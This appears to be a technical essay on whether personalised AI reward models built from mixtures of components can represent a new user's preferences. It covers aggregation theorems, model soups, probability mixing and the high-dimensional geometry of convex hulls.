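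Under Bradley–Terry, choice probabilities reveal the size of each reward difference, so they can replace choices between lotteries over chatbot responses, which nobody asks users to make. The person at (1, −0.5) picks the detailed response over the terse one 92% of the time and the witty response over the terse one 62% of the time. Only weights of 1 and −0.5 reproduce both percentages, but estimating such percentages takes many comparisons. A large and varied set of responses would also narrow the range of possible weights.

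In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) note that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake. Their own proof shows how the number of options matters. They write the utilities as a table with a row for each individual and a column for each option. Suppose that in every row, the entry for option D equals the sum of the entries for A and B minus the entry for C. Everyone is then indifferent between a coin flip over A and B and a coin flip over C and D. The planner must be indifferent too, which fixes the planner's utility for D given its utilities for A, B and C.

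If no column depends on the others in this way, signed weights and a constant can fit any preference. Two components are enough to fit any rewards for the terse, detailed and witty responses. So when a signed model fits a short list of responses perfectly, we learn little about whether the person is inside the span.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails when people use their own subjective probabilities. This complicates inferring values from choices. Suppose every component favours an answer that recommends a certain treatment, and a new user rejects that answer because they believe the treatment is dangerous. The user may care about health just as much as everyone else, but their choices still put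 them outside the cone. Farkas' lemma applies to the rewards that explain people's choices, and those rewards combine their values with their beliefs.

### How far outside?

So far a person either respects every agreement among the components or does not. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, asks what happens when the planner respects them approximately. The measure of a violation is the amount of utility at stake. If every individual ranks x at least as high as y, but the planner gives y a higher utility, the violation is u(y) − u(x). Nascimento proves that if no violation exceeds ε, some non-negative weights and a constant b satisfy

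|u(x) − (a₁u₁(x) + … + a_N u_N(x) + b)| ≤ ε/2 for every option x

The distance between the planner and the nearest mixture is therefore at most half the largest violation. It is exactly half when the utilities are continuous and the set of options is compact, which roughly means that the set is bounded and includes its edges. The set of all lotteries over a finite list of responses is compact. The proof requires finitely many individuals.

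In the coin-flip example, the person's largest violation comes from comparing the witty response with a lottery that gives the detailed response two times in three and the terse one otherwise. Both have 2 units of detail, and the witty response has more humour, so neither component prefers the lottery. The person values the lottery at 1.67 and the witty response at 0.5, a violation of 1.17. The closest mixture puts a weight of 0.83 on detail and none on humour. Once the constant is set to balance the errors, the mixture's rewards are off by 0.58 on each response, exactly half the violation.

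An error of this size can noticeably distort the predicted choices. The person picks the witty response over the terse one 62% of the time, while the closest mixture predicts 84%. Lotteries are essential here too, because the person violates no agreement when comparing the three responses themselves. A bound based only on those pairs would wrongly put the distance at zero.

One of Nascimento's examples shows how close a planner outside the span can be to it. One individual likes only the first of three outcomes, and the other likes the second and third equally and gets nothing from the first. Both are therefore indifferent between the second and third. The planner values the first outcome at 0, the second at α and the third at 1. If α is 0.9, the largest violation is 0.1, and a mixture comes within 0.05 of the planner's utility on every outcome. If α is 0, the violation is 1, the full range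 of the planner's utility, and no mixture does better than giving all three outcomes the same value.

The distance in the theorem is the distance to the cone, since the weights can sum to any total. The person at (3, 1) is therefore at distance zero, even though simplex weights can't match the strength of their preferences. The distance also scales with the person's utility, so someone who feels twice as strongly about everything is twice as far away and has violations twice as large. A small ε can still do harm if it is large compared with the differences between the responses a person usually sees.

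Nascimento also considers a planner who follows the individuals only when each one's preference is stronger than that individual's threshold. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the planner's preferences are again close to a mixture, with a gap that depends on the thresholds and the weights. Some users may similarly follow the components on clear cases and depart from them on close ones.

### Ideal points

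PAL-A's ideal points have a counterpart in spatial voting theory, a field of political science in which each voter has an ideal policy and likes other policies less the further away they are. Political scientists call these preferences Euclidean. According to *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and colleagues, 1987), the policies that no alternative beats unanimously make up the convex hull of the voters' ideal points.

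*On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) gives a short proof that if a policy z lies outside the hull of the voters' ideal points, the hull contains a policy that every voter prefers to z. If w is the point in the hull nearest to z, every ideal point lies on w's side of the flat boundary halfway between them, so every voter prefers w. Conversely, if z is inside the hull, the voters cannot all prefer some other policy y. If they did, every ideal point, and therefore the whole hull, would lie on y's side of the boundary between y and z. That is impossible, because z is in the hull and lies on the other side.

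The agreement extends to every blend of the components. *Directional approach to gradual cover* (2020), a paper about where to place facilities, cites a 1973 result by Wendell and Hurter that w is closer than z to every point in the hull. So if z is the ideal response of a new user outside the hull, every blend of the prototypes prefers w to z. In the earlier example about summaries, both prototypes and every blend of them prefer 150 words to the 250 the user wanted.

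With ideal points, unlike linear rewards, nobody outside the hull can rank everything as some blend does. The reason becomes clear when the squared distance is written out. For an ideal point a,

−‖x − a‖² = 2a · x − ‖x‖² − ‖a‖²

The last term is the same for every response x, so it doesn't affect any choice. The remaining terms form a linear reward with one additional feature, ‖x‖², on which everyone places the same value, −1. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi assume a shared value of this kind, and it forces the weights to sum to one. The proof requires a flat hull, so it covers PAL-A only when the mapping f is linear.

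### When an outsider looks like an insider

A person outside the cone would disagree with all the components on some comparison, but the system may never ask about it. Suppose the person at (1, −0.5) answers random questions without noise. Each question has a 14.8% chance of revealing such a disagreement. The chance that a blend of the components still fits all their answers is 20% after ten questions and 4% after twenty.

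When answers are noisy, it takes many more of them to show that this person is outside the hull. If the responses differ by (0.2, 0.8), this person rejects the one that both components favour 55% of the time, but someone inside the hull at (1, 0) also rejects it 45% of the time. Telling these two people apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 270 answers to such questions. If the responses differ by (2, 8) instead, the person outside the hull rejects the favoured response 88% of the time and nobody inside rejects it more than 12% of the time, so a handful of answers would usually be enough.

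Comparisons on which the components disagree are often the most useful for estimating a person's weights, so a personalised system may have little reason to use those on which the components all agree. Without these, it could not detect that a person is outside the cone, and its estimates could become more certain even though no weights describe that person's preferences. How often this happens depends on how many people are outside the cone, which geometry alone cannot determine.

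### Majorities and unanimity

A person can disagree with most of the components and still be inside the hull. Suppose three components weight detail and humour at (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). The first two favour a response with one more unit of detail and one less of humour. A person at (0.1, 0.9) rejects it, but is a blend of the first and last components. A minority taste is outside the hull only if no component shares enough of it.

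A series of majority votes can also end outside the hull, even though every voter would prefer to move back to the nearest point in it. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello recall a 1976 result by Richard McKelvey about spatial voting. If every policy loses to some other policy by majority vote, someone who controls the order of the votes can lead the group from any policy to any other, including one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

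The difference also matters for a single shared reward model. When the reward function can take any form and every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains. A response's Borda count is the number of points it earns, with one point from each voter for every response that voter ranks below it. Suppose 51 people rank A above B above C, and 49 rank B above C above A. B earns 149 points and A earns 102, so B comes first even though a majority prefers A. The Borda count also ranks B above C, as every voter does.

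A linear reward model can rank two candidates in the wrong order even when every voter agrees on the right one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) contrasts this result with earlier work in which unrestricted Bradley–Terry models respected unanimity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the counterexample, in which all voters rank two candidates the same way, but the candidates differ by only a tiny amount. Training minimises the total error across all comparisons, and the resulting model reverses the order of these two. The failure affects a wide class of training losses, including the standard Bradley–Terry loss. On synthetic and real preference data, an algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) violates both unanimous and majority rankings less often than linear Bradley–Terry training does.

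By Farkas' lemma, a linear reward that overturns a unanimous judgement lies outside the cone of the people whose choices produced it. Mixing preserves agreement among components, but it can't correct a component that contradicts the raters. If that component is the system's only one, a new user who shares the raters' unanimous judgement is outside the system's cone. When a few components represent thousands of people, all the components may agree on a judgement that hundreds of raters rejected. A new user who shares those raters' view is then outside the cone, even though hundreds of people in the training population hold it.

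## What changes when model weights or output probabilities are mixed instead of rewards?

A blend of rewards describes what a person prefers, but the system still needs a language model that writes such responses. Training one for every blend would cost too much, so some developers train a few in advance and mix them. They can average the models' weights, which are the numbers inside each network, or combine the probabilities the models assign to each response. Combining the probabilities of whole responses preserves the unanimity condition. Averaging weights doesn't guarantee it, and can also fail people whose preferences are an exact blend of the rewards.

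### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, mix models in three steps:

1. Copy one pre-trained model several times and fine-tune each copy on a different reward. The results are the experts.
2. Choose simplex weights for the user. If the user's own balance between the rewards is known, those numbers usually work well. Otherwise, try many sets of weights and keep the one whose model scores best by the user's standard on some test prompts.
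3. Average the experts' parameters with those weights, and run the single model that results.

With two rewards, two rounds of fine-tuning are enough for every possible balance between them. The usual alternative, blending the rewards before training, takes a new round for each balance.

It isn't obvious that averaging should work. A neural network is highly nonlinear, and the average of two working networks is often useless. Rame and colleagues rely on an empirical finding called linear mode connectivity. For experts with parameters θ₁ to θ_N and any simplex weights λ₁ to λ_N, they assume that every reward R satisfies

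R(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R(θ₁) + … + λ_N R(θ_N)

Mixing weights is assumed to produce a model that scores at least the weighted average of the experts' rewards. If one expert scores 10 on a reward and the other scores 4, a model that averages their weights equally must score at least 7 for the assumption to hold. It tends to hold when the experts start from the same pre-trained model, because fine-tuning then leaves their parameters close together. It fails for networks trained from scratch.

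A second assumption is that the soups include the best available trade-offs, known as the Pareto front. A model is on the front if no other model improves one reward without lowering another. If this assumption holds, for every user whose reward is an average of the training rewards with nonnegative weights that sum to one, some soup is optimal.

The experiments mostly support both assumptions. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small language model, to summarise text under two reward models, and compared the soups with models trained directly on blended rewards. They measured the area between each trade-off curve and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Soups scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while the directly trained models scored 0.340 and 1.186. Both methods scored 0.140 on image captions.

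With two rewards for the beauty of generated images, a soup with 10% or 20% of the second expert beat the first expert on the first expert's own reward. Averaging parameters can therefore produce a model that scores higher than every component, which blending the experts' scores cannot do. A user still can't steer the model towards a preference that the components lack.

Soups did worse when the rewards conflicted. Training on blended rewards beat soups when one of two captioning rewards was METEOR, which conflicted with the other metrics, and soups of image models deteriorated when the researchers added a reward that was inversely related to image quality. Rame and colleagues expect soups to do less well when rewards are fully opposed, because the experts' parameters then move further apart. They also acknowledge that linear mode connectivity lacks a full theoretical explanation, and that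 their theory covers only users whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards.

Some of the metrics used to judge the caption models could not be reproduced by any weighted sum of the training rewards, and intermediate soups beat both experts on them. This is mildly encouraging for people whose values lie outside the span of the training rewards. But most of these metrics, like the training rewards, count the words that a caption shares with human-written ones. An unfamiliar set of values might differ from the training rewards much more than these metrics do.

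### Soups of opposed styles

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained six expert models in three conflicting pairs. One pair answers for a primary school pupil or a PhD student, another answers concisely or exhaustively, and the last answers in a friendly or an unfriendly manner. A user picks one side of each pair, which gives eight possible combinations, and the system averages the parameters of the three matching experts. GPT-4 supplied the training preferences.

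On 50 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the soups won an average of 55.2% of their comparisons with five other methods, the highest rate of the six. Human judges ranked them second, at 55.3%. A single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into its prompt, came first with 58.7%. In direct comparisons, humans chose that model over the soups 56% of the time, while GPT-4 slightly preferred the soups. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data.

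Opposed pairs address the main limit on non-negative weights. If each pair were exactly opposed, any change within these three dimensions would lower at least one of the six underlying rewards, so their cone would include every ranking that depends only on those dimensions. However, blending weakens each style. An equal blend of rewards at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so a user who wants all three styles gets each at a third of the strength that its expert learned.

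A style outside the three dimensions still needs a new expert. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic answers, they trained two more experts and reused the old ones, while the rival model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. The merged models then won 59% of comparisons with the rival, as judged by GPT-4. This method extends the hull with little extra training, provided someone has already identified the missing preference. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that real people "may not be bound by pre-defined preferences".

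### When the best compromise isn't in the soup

Averaging parameters can fail a user whose reward is an exact half-and-half blend of the training rewards. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, demonstrate this with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

R₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

R₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). For a user who weights them equally, the blended reward is highest at (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. The equal soup is at (2, 0) and scores −3.5. Adjusting the mixing weights can raise the score to −2.86, but no soup reaches −2.6, because every soup lies on the straight line between the two experts and (2, −0.6) does not.

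The problem arises because the 4 in the second reward penalizes errors in y four times as heavily as errors in x. Rame and colleagues prove that a soup can be optimal for every blend if each reward falls off equally fast in all directions. For two rewards with simple curved shapes, they also bound how far a soup can fall short of the best model when this condition isn't met. Suppose each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other's, so an equal soup scores 0.75 on both. If the rewards' rates of decline differ by a factor of at most 2 in any direction, the best model for an equal blend scores no more than 0.78. If they differ by a factor of 10, it could score as much as 0.92.

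Xie and colleagues' solution, Bone Soup, is to train each expert on a blend of the rewards. In the example, one expert trains on 40% of R₁ and 60% of R₂, and the other on the reverse. Averaging the experts gives (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point. Because both experts are trained on blends, serving someone who cares about only one reward requires negative merging coefficients.

The researchers then compared the methods on language models, using the area that each set of trade-offs covers, so larger is better:

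| Trade-off | Rewarded soups | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful or harmless answers | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful or humorous answers | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful or generally preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factual or relevant answers | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete or relevant answers | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual or complete answers | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Bone Soup did better on all six, so plain averaging evidently misses some good trade-offs. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because Bone Soup also moves the merged model further from its starting point, which may account for part of the improvement. Reward models and GPT-4 did all the judging, so it isn't clear how much of the difference a person would notice.

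### Averaged parameters can overturn an agreement

Mixed rewards satisfy the unanimity condition because the mixture's score is a weighted average of the components' scores. Averaging parameters can violate the condition. For example, a tiny network might multiply two parameters, u and v, to get the amount by which response A outscores response B. One expert has u = 3 and v = 1, and the other has u = −1 and v = −3. Both products are 3, so both experts favour A. Averaging the parameters gives u = 1 and v = −1, whose product is −1, so the averaged network favours B.

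Language models multiply parameters in this way throughout, since each layer's output feeds the next. For the tiny network, the average of the experts' scores exceeds the soup's score by exactly

(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂) / 4

This is 4 in the example. If the second expert were at (3.2, 0.9) instead, the gap would be 0.005 in the other direction, and the soup would behave almost exactly like a blend of scores. Rame and colleagues show that the same holds for large networks, where the gap shrinks with the square of the distance between the experts.

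Fine-tuned experts are often close enough for this to help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, fine-tuned an image classifier on eight tasks and found that the total change in its parameters was between 1% and 2% of their original size. But closeness is a matter of degree, and it doesn't guarantee that a soup will preserve every unanimous judgement. Linear mode connectivity doesn't guarantee this either, because it concerns a reward averaged over many prompts, and a soup can do well on average while reversing a unanimous judgement on one prompt.

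Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that averaging the weights of two models can give different results even when the models' behaviour is unchanged. They fine-tuned one model for relevance and another for factual accuracy, and the averaged models, or soups, performed reasonably well. They then reversed the signs of two sets of parameters in the last two layers of one model. The network multiplies these sets together, so the signs cancel and the model's outputs stay the same, but the soups became noticeably worse. Two models that represent the same people's values equally well can therefore produce different soups.

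Averaging the weights of expert models need not average their preferences. The resulting model, called a soup, may have preferences outside the convex hull of the experts' preferences, but the user can't control in which direction. In practice, this is more of a risk to people inside the hull than an opportunity for people outside it.

### Averaging output probabilities

A system can also leave the experts unchanged and average their output probabilities. If expert i gives response y the probability πᵢ(y), the mixture gives it

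π(y) = w₁π₁(y) + … + w_Kπ_K(y)

When output probabilities are mixed with simplex weights, the mixture's probability for a response lies between the smallest and largest of the experts' probabilities. If every expert gives a newcomer's favourite response a probability of 1% or less, so does every mixture. Mixing this way is equivalent to choosing an expert at random for each response, with the weights as the chances, so every response is one that an expert could have produced on its own.

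The limit applies only to whatever the system averages. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a system that averages two experts' probabilities at every token can give a whole response a higher probability than either expert does. For example, one expert might give the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each expert would write the full response 9% of the time. Averaging gives each token a probability of 0.5, so the system would write the full response 25% of the time.

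"Mixture of experts", in its older sense, refers to this kind of combination. Several complete models each produce an output, and a small gating network assigns them nonnegative weights that sum to one. The weights may change from prompt to prompt, but for any given prompt the combined output stays in the convex hull of the experts' outputs.

In most large language models described as mixtures of experts, the experts are small blocks inside a layer, and none of them can write a response alone. For each token, a router in each layer selects a few blocks, and the weighted sum of their outputs passes to the next layer. A model with 32 such layers that picks two of eight blocks in each has 28 possible pairs per layer and about 10⁴⁶ possible routes. Later layers also transform the sums nonlinearly, so simplex weights in the router don't confine the model's behaviour to a hull of whole-model outputs.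 Training still limits what the model can do, but the geometry of the earlier sections doesn't describe that limit.

### Multiplying output probabilities

Instead of adding the experts' probabilities, a system can raise each one to the power of its weight, multiply the results, and rescale them so that they sum to one. With two equally weighted experts and three possible responses, the two methods give very different answers:

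| | First response | Middle response | Last response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 39% | 60% |
| Averaged | 30.5% | 39% | 30.5% |
| Multiplied and rescaled | 14% | 72% | 14% |

Multiplying the two experts' output probabilities produces the middle response 72% of the time, although neither expert alone would write it more than 39% of the time. Multiplying penalises any response that one expert rarely writes, while averaging keeps each expert's favourite fairly likely. Someone who wants a compromise will probably prefer multiplying, but someone who wants variety might prefer averaging.

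The product is outside the hull of the experts' probabilities but inside the hull of their rewards. The middle response is 0.65 times as probable as the first under Expert 1 and 39 times as probable under Expert 2. Under the product it is about 5 times as probable, which is between the two. If every expert gives one response at least as much probability as another, the product does too.

The connection to rewards is exact if all the experts come from the same base model and their developers used the usual penalty for moving away from it, known as the KL penalty, with the same strength β. RLHF with this penalty has a known ideal solution:

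πᵢ(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(Rᵢ(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Multiplying the experts adds their exponents:

π₁(y)^w₁ · … · π_K(y)^w_K ∝ π_base(y)^(w₁ + … + w_K) · exp((w₁R₁(y) + … + w_K R_K(y))/β)

Simplex weights sum to one, so the base model appears exactly once and the right-hand side is the ideal model for the averaged reward. In principle, multiplying the experts gives the same result as retraining on that reward, so the same people are inside the hull.

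The penalty makes this possible because it leaves every expert with some probability on lower-reward responses. Shi and colleagues give an example of what happens without it. Each of two experts always writes the response that scores 1 on its own reward and −1 on the other's. Two other responses are possible, one scoring 0.5 on both rewards and the other scoring 0 on both. An equal blend should choose the one that scores 0.5, but neither expert gives either response any probability, so no method that uses only the experts' outputs can identify the better one.

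Multiplying output probabilities can also restore a diluted preference. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) raises a tuned model's probabilities to the power λ and its base model's to the power 1 − λ, then multiplies them. The result is the model that training with a penalty of β/λ would ideally have produced. Setting λ to 3 would undo the dilution in the three-style example. This only moves the user outwards within the cone, so the ranking of responses stays the same.

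Real systems only approximate this theory. The experts are never perfectly trained, and Shi and colleagues multiply probabilities one token at a time because rescaling over all possible responses is impossible. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, it scored 0.44 and rewarded soups scored 0.39. It scored higher than soups for seven of ten sets of weights. Soups scored higher for the other three, including the set with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, where they scored 1.27 against 1.19. The Bone Soup experiments found even smaller differences. Multiplication scored 1.08 and rewarded soups 1.06 on helpfulness and harmlessness, while on helpfulness and humour multiplication scored 1.09 and soups 1.12.

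Multiplying the experts' token probabilities is easier to reason about than averaging their parameters, but it requires running every expert at once. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, object to the memory this takes, although they agree that controlling a model at its output is more direct than controlling it through its parameters. The two methods are equivalent if the experts differ only in a final linear layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token. Averaging the experts' parameters then averages those scores, which is the same as multiplying the token probabilities.

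### Trade-offs that linear weights miss

A system can have an accurate reward for everything a person cares about and still be unable to match their preferences, because the person doesn't trade those things off at a fixed rate.

Suppose a system can give three answers, with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The balanced answer is on the Pareto front, since neither of the others beats it on both scores. But no simplex weights select it, because its weighted score is always 4 and at least one of the others always scores 5 or more. The balanced answer lies on a concave part of the front, and maximising a weighted sum finds only the convex part, as Xie and colleagues note in both papers. Someone who judges an answer by its lower score would still choose the balanced one.

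Minimum thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose a user wants the funniest answer that scores at least 8 for accuracy, and the available answers score (8, 3), (7, 10) and (10, 0) for accuracy and humour. The user would pick the first, but no weighted sum ranks it highest, because accuracy would need more than 7 times the weight of humour to beat the second answer and less than 1.5 times to beat the third.

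A developer can instead apply a threshold when choosing the mixing coefficients. Li and colleagues do this for merged image classifiers, looking for coefficients that maximise accuracy on one task while every other task reaches a minimum. With eight tasks, a direct search of 250 combinations found solutions when the minimum was 40% of a specialised model's accuracy, but none when it was 65%. The threshold applies only to average performance, so individual answers can still fall below it.

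Absolute rules are harder still to express with a weighted sum. A user might refuse any recipe that breaks a religious dietary rule, however good it tastes. If one reward gives permitted recipes 1 and forbidden ones 0, and another scores taste from 0 to 10, a weighted sum can express this rule by giving the first reward more than 10/11 of the weight. The blandest permitted recipe then outscores the tastiest forbidden one. This wouldn't work if breaches came in degrees, because a small enough breach would always lower the total less than some improvement in taste would raise it.

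Even the yes-or-no version works badly in a language model. Suppose the rule has 95% of the weight, β is 0.1, and the base model is equally likely to write either of two recipes. Given the blandest permitted recipe and the tastiest forbidden one, the trained model writes the forbidden one about once in 91 attempts. Given two permitted recipes whose taste scores are one point apart, it writes the tastier one only 62% of the time.

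One reply is that the system can randomise. Choosing between the answers at (10, 0) and (0, 10) with equal probability averages (5, 5), which beats the balanced answer on both scores. Language models already sample their responses, so if a model can assign them any probabilities, its front of average scores has no dents. Randomising suits a user who cares about the average over many conversations, but not one who needs each answer to be balanced, because every answer they receive scores zero on one of the two scores. In the accuracy example, mixing the second and third answers two to one averages 8 for accuracy and 6.7 for humour, but two answers in three fall below the user's minimum.

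Nonlinear scoring can be applied to each answer individually. A system could rank responses by their lowest score, which selects the balanced answer at (4, 4), or discard every response that breaks a rule before comparing the rest. Either method requires the separate rewards, not just the trained experts, and the right response must be among the candidates. Suppose the three answers in the first example are equally likely under the base model, and the system draws ten candidates from the model for an equal blend of the two rewards. With β = 1, the balanced answer has a 16% chance on each draw, so it will probably be among the ten. With β = 0.1, its chance on each draw is about one in 44,000, so it will almost never be among them.

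## How likely is a new person to fall outside the hull?

If people's values vary along more than a few dozen dimensions, a new person will almost certainly fall outside the hull, even if the system keeps every member of the training population as a separate component. In one dimension, the hull of 1,000 people runs from the lowest value to the highest, and a newcomer from the same population has about a 2 in 1,000 chance of falling outside it. With each extra dimension, people can be unusual in another way, and the hull contains a newcomer only if it encloses their whole combination of values.

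Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, report a theorem that Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi published in 1988. If N people are spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, and N is below 2^(d/2)/d, the chance that a newcomer from the same ball lies inside their hull approaches zero as d grows. As a rough guide, the training population needs to be larger than this threshold, which is about 51 people for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50 and 14 billion for 80, more than the number of people alive.

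Balestriero and colleagues add that the chance rises to one above this threshold, which is too optimistic. The original theorem is about how many people one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others, and that happens long before the hull contains most newcomers. An argument that György Elekes published in 1986 shows the difference. For each person, draw a small ball whose diameter is the line from the centre of the population to that person. A blend is a weighted average, so at least one person lies at least as far out in the blend's direction as the blend itself, and that person's small ball contains the blend. The small balls therefore cover the whole hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume, which gives

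chance that a newcomer is inside ≤ N / 2^d

With 51 people in 20 dimensions, the chance that a new person falls inside the hull is at most about one in 20,000. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) proves that the hull's share of the ball's volume approaches e^(−x) when the number of points N grows like (d/2x)^(d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. At d = 20, this formula gives roughly 390 billion people for an even chance, though it is exact only in the limit of many dimensions.

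A ball is especially hard to fill. For people spread evenly over a cube, *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives a lower threshold of about 2.14^d, or 4 million people in 20 dimensions, but this still grows exponentially. *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis, 2022) reports a similar result for all log-concave distributions, a family that includes bell curves and even spreads over any convex shape. Unless N grows roughly exponentially with d, a new person will almost certainly fall outside the hull. Stretching or tilting the population doesn't change this chance, so correlations between tastes don't make newcomers more likely to fall inside, as long as every dimension keeps some variation.

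### Why image classifiers cope

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real data. They took the 512 numbers with which a trained image-recognition network describes each picture, kept 10, 20 or 30 of them at random, and counted how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
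| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

ImageNet had a million training images and the other datasets had 50,000. Networks classify new images from these datasets well, even though nearly all of those images lie outside the hull of the training set when all dimensions are included. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside a hull does not by itself predict failure.

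This is reassuring only for models that can compute something new outside the hull. A straight line fitted to data between 0 and 10 gives a different prediction at 12 than at 10. A classifier can likewise respond to features of an unfamiliar image, because the hull of its training inputs doesn't limit its outputs. But with simplex weights, someone outside the hull still gets a reward function from inside it, however flexible the network that computed the components.

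A personalised reward model therefore handles unfamiliar responses and unfamiliar people differently. It takes a new response as input and may score it sensibly even if the response's embedding lies outside the hull of the training responses, but it represents a new person only as a set of weights.

In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found the nearest blend of training images to each test image, using simplex weights. Few-shot adaptation does something similar for a person. The difference between the image and the blend tended to involve the object in the picture, so a blend can lose information about that object. A classifier still receives the original image, but a simplex-weighted reward model can represent a person only as a blend.

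### Prototypes and archetypes

In the theorems, every person is a corner of the hull, but real systems use only a few components. The hull of K components has at most K − 1 dimensions. If people vary along K or more dimensions, the hull is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and the chance that a newcomer lies on it is zero.

The hull shrinks further if the components are cluster centres. Standard clustering places each centre at the average of the people assigned to it, and that average lies inside the group. If one taste follows a bell curve and a developer splits the population into two clusters, the centres lie 0.8 standard deviations either side of the mean. The hull between them leaves out 42% of the population, whereas a hull between the two most extreme members would include everyone.

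Archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994, is a way to find those extremes. It chooses K points, each a blend of real people, so that blends of the K points reproduce everyone's values with the smallest total squared error. Only people outside the hull of the K points add to the error, so the best points lie at the edge of the population. One erratic rater can pull one of the points toward their answers, which is a serious risk when each person has answered only 15 questions.

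Even perfectly placed archetypes enclose few people in higher dimensions. If people are spread evenly over a disc, the best three archetypes enclose 41% of them. In three dimensions the best four enclose 12%, and in six dimensions the best seven enclose 0.1%. To enclose everyone in six dimensions, seven corners would have to be six times as far from the centre as the most extreme person. LoRe's unbounded basis functions could do this in principle, but archetypal analysis can't, because its corners must be blends of real people.

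### How many answer patterns can five weights produce?

With signed weights, a person can fall outside the hull but must still lie in the span. Thomas Cover's counting theorem (1965) shows how restrictive that is. Suppose a model has fixed features and gives each person two signed weights. Only the direction of the weights affects which response scores higher, so each person is a point on a circle. Each comparison between two responses divides the circle at two opposite points, and a different response scores higher on each side. Fifty comparisons cut the circle into at most 100 arcs, so the model can produce at most 100 different sets of answers.

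For K weights and n comparisons, the number is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, K−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This assumes that the comparisons are in general position, meaning that no K of them are linearly dependent. Otherwise the number is smaller. Five weights and 50 comparisons give 463,052 patterns, out of 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Simplex weights on five components produce at most 251,176.

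Most of those quadrillion patterns are random strings of answers that nobody would give, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. It is fairer to assume that people's tastes depend on ten features, of which the model has five. Different weights on the ten features can produce 5.2 billion patterns, and the model can reproduce at most one in 11,000 of them. Many of the others differ in only a few answers from one the model can reproduce, so this ratio isn't an error rate.

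### Do people differ in only a few ways?

The sample needed to enclose new people depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the population. Balestriero and colleagues generated data along a single winding curve, and the sample needed to enclose new points still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through. When the data instead filled a flat four-dimensional space, adding further dimensions around it made no difference. Defenders of small models can reply that real tastes are correlated and vary along few dimensions, but this makes new people easier to enclose only if those tastes also lie in a low-dimensional flat space. *PReF*, the signed-weight method of Shenfeld and colleagues, depends on tastes being correlated in this way. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) explicitly assumes that a user's preferences lie on a smooth, low-dimensional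 surface, which could still curve through many dimensions.

The lowest estimate of that number, about six, comes from Shenfeld and colleagues. On PRISM, their predictions improved little beyond six base functions, and a direct analysis of the table of answers also levelled off near six. However, those answers came from language models simulating users, because too few people in the original data had judged the same responses. Simulated users may differ in fewer ways than real ones. Each was also limited to 40 comparisons, which makes extra weights harder to estimate even if they describe real differences.

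In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 human choices between chatbot answers. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which they grouped into 230 categories. The 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data covered over 89% of the distinct preferences. The figure of 21 counts reasons for choices rather than ways in which people differ. For example, clarity was a reason for 48% of the choices, but it adds no dimension if everyone wants it. The 1% cut-off also removes rare preferences, which are the ones most likely to put someone outside the hull.

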